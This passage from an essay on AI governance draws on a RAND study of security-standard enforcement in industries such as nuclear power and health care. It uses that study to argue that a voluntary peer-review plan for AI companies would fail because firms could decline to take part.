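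*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, gives another reason to doubt that peer review would be enough. It examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems needed four things to work well: capable leadership and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained.

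Mitch and colleagues used these cases and expert interviews to judge several options for AI. They expected government-enforced standards to give the most security and compliance, but also to burden companies the most. They rated an industry-run certification scheme medium-low on both security and compliance, because companies could stay out and the scheme might weaken its standards to attract them. Such a scheme would be cheaper for the companies and could draw on their technical knowledge.

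These ratings are judgments about systems that do not exist yet, and they cover only protection against theft and misuse, which is part of what a regulator would review during training. They still show a weakness in Victor's plan. A company that expected to do badly in a peer review could refuse to join, and the members could not force it to admit reviewers.
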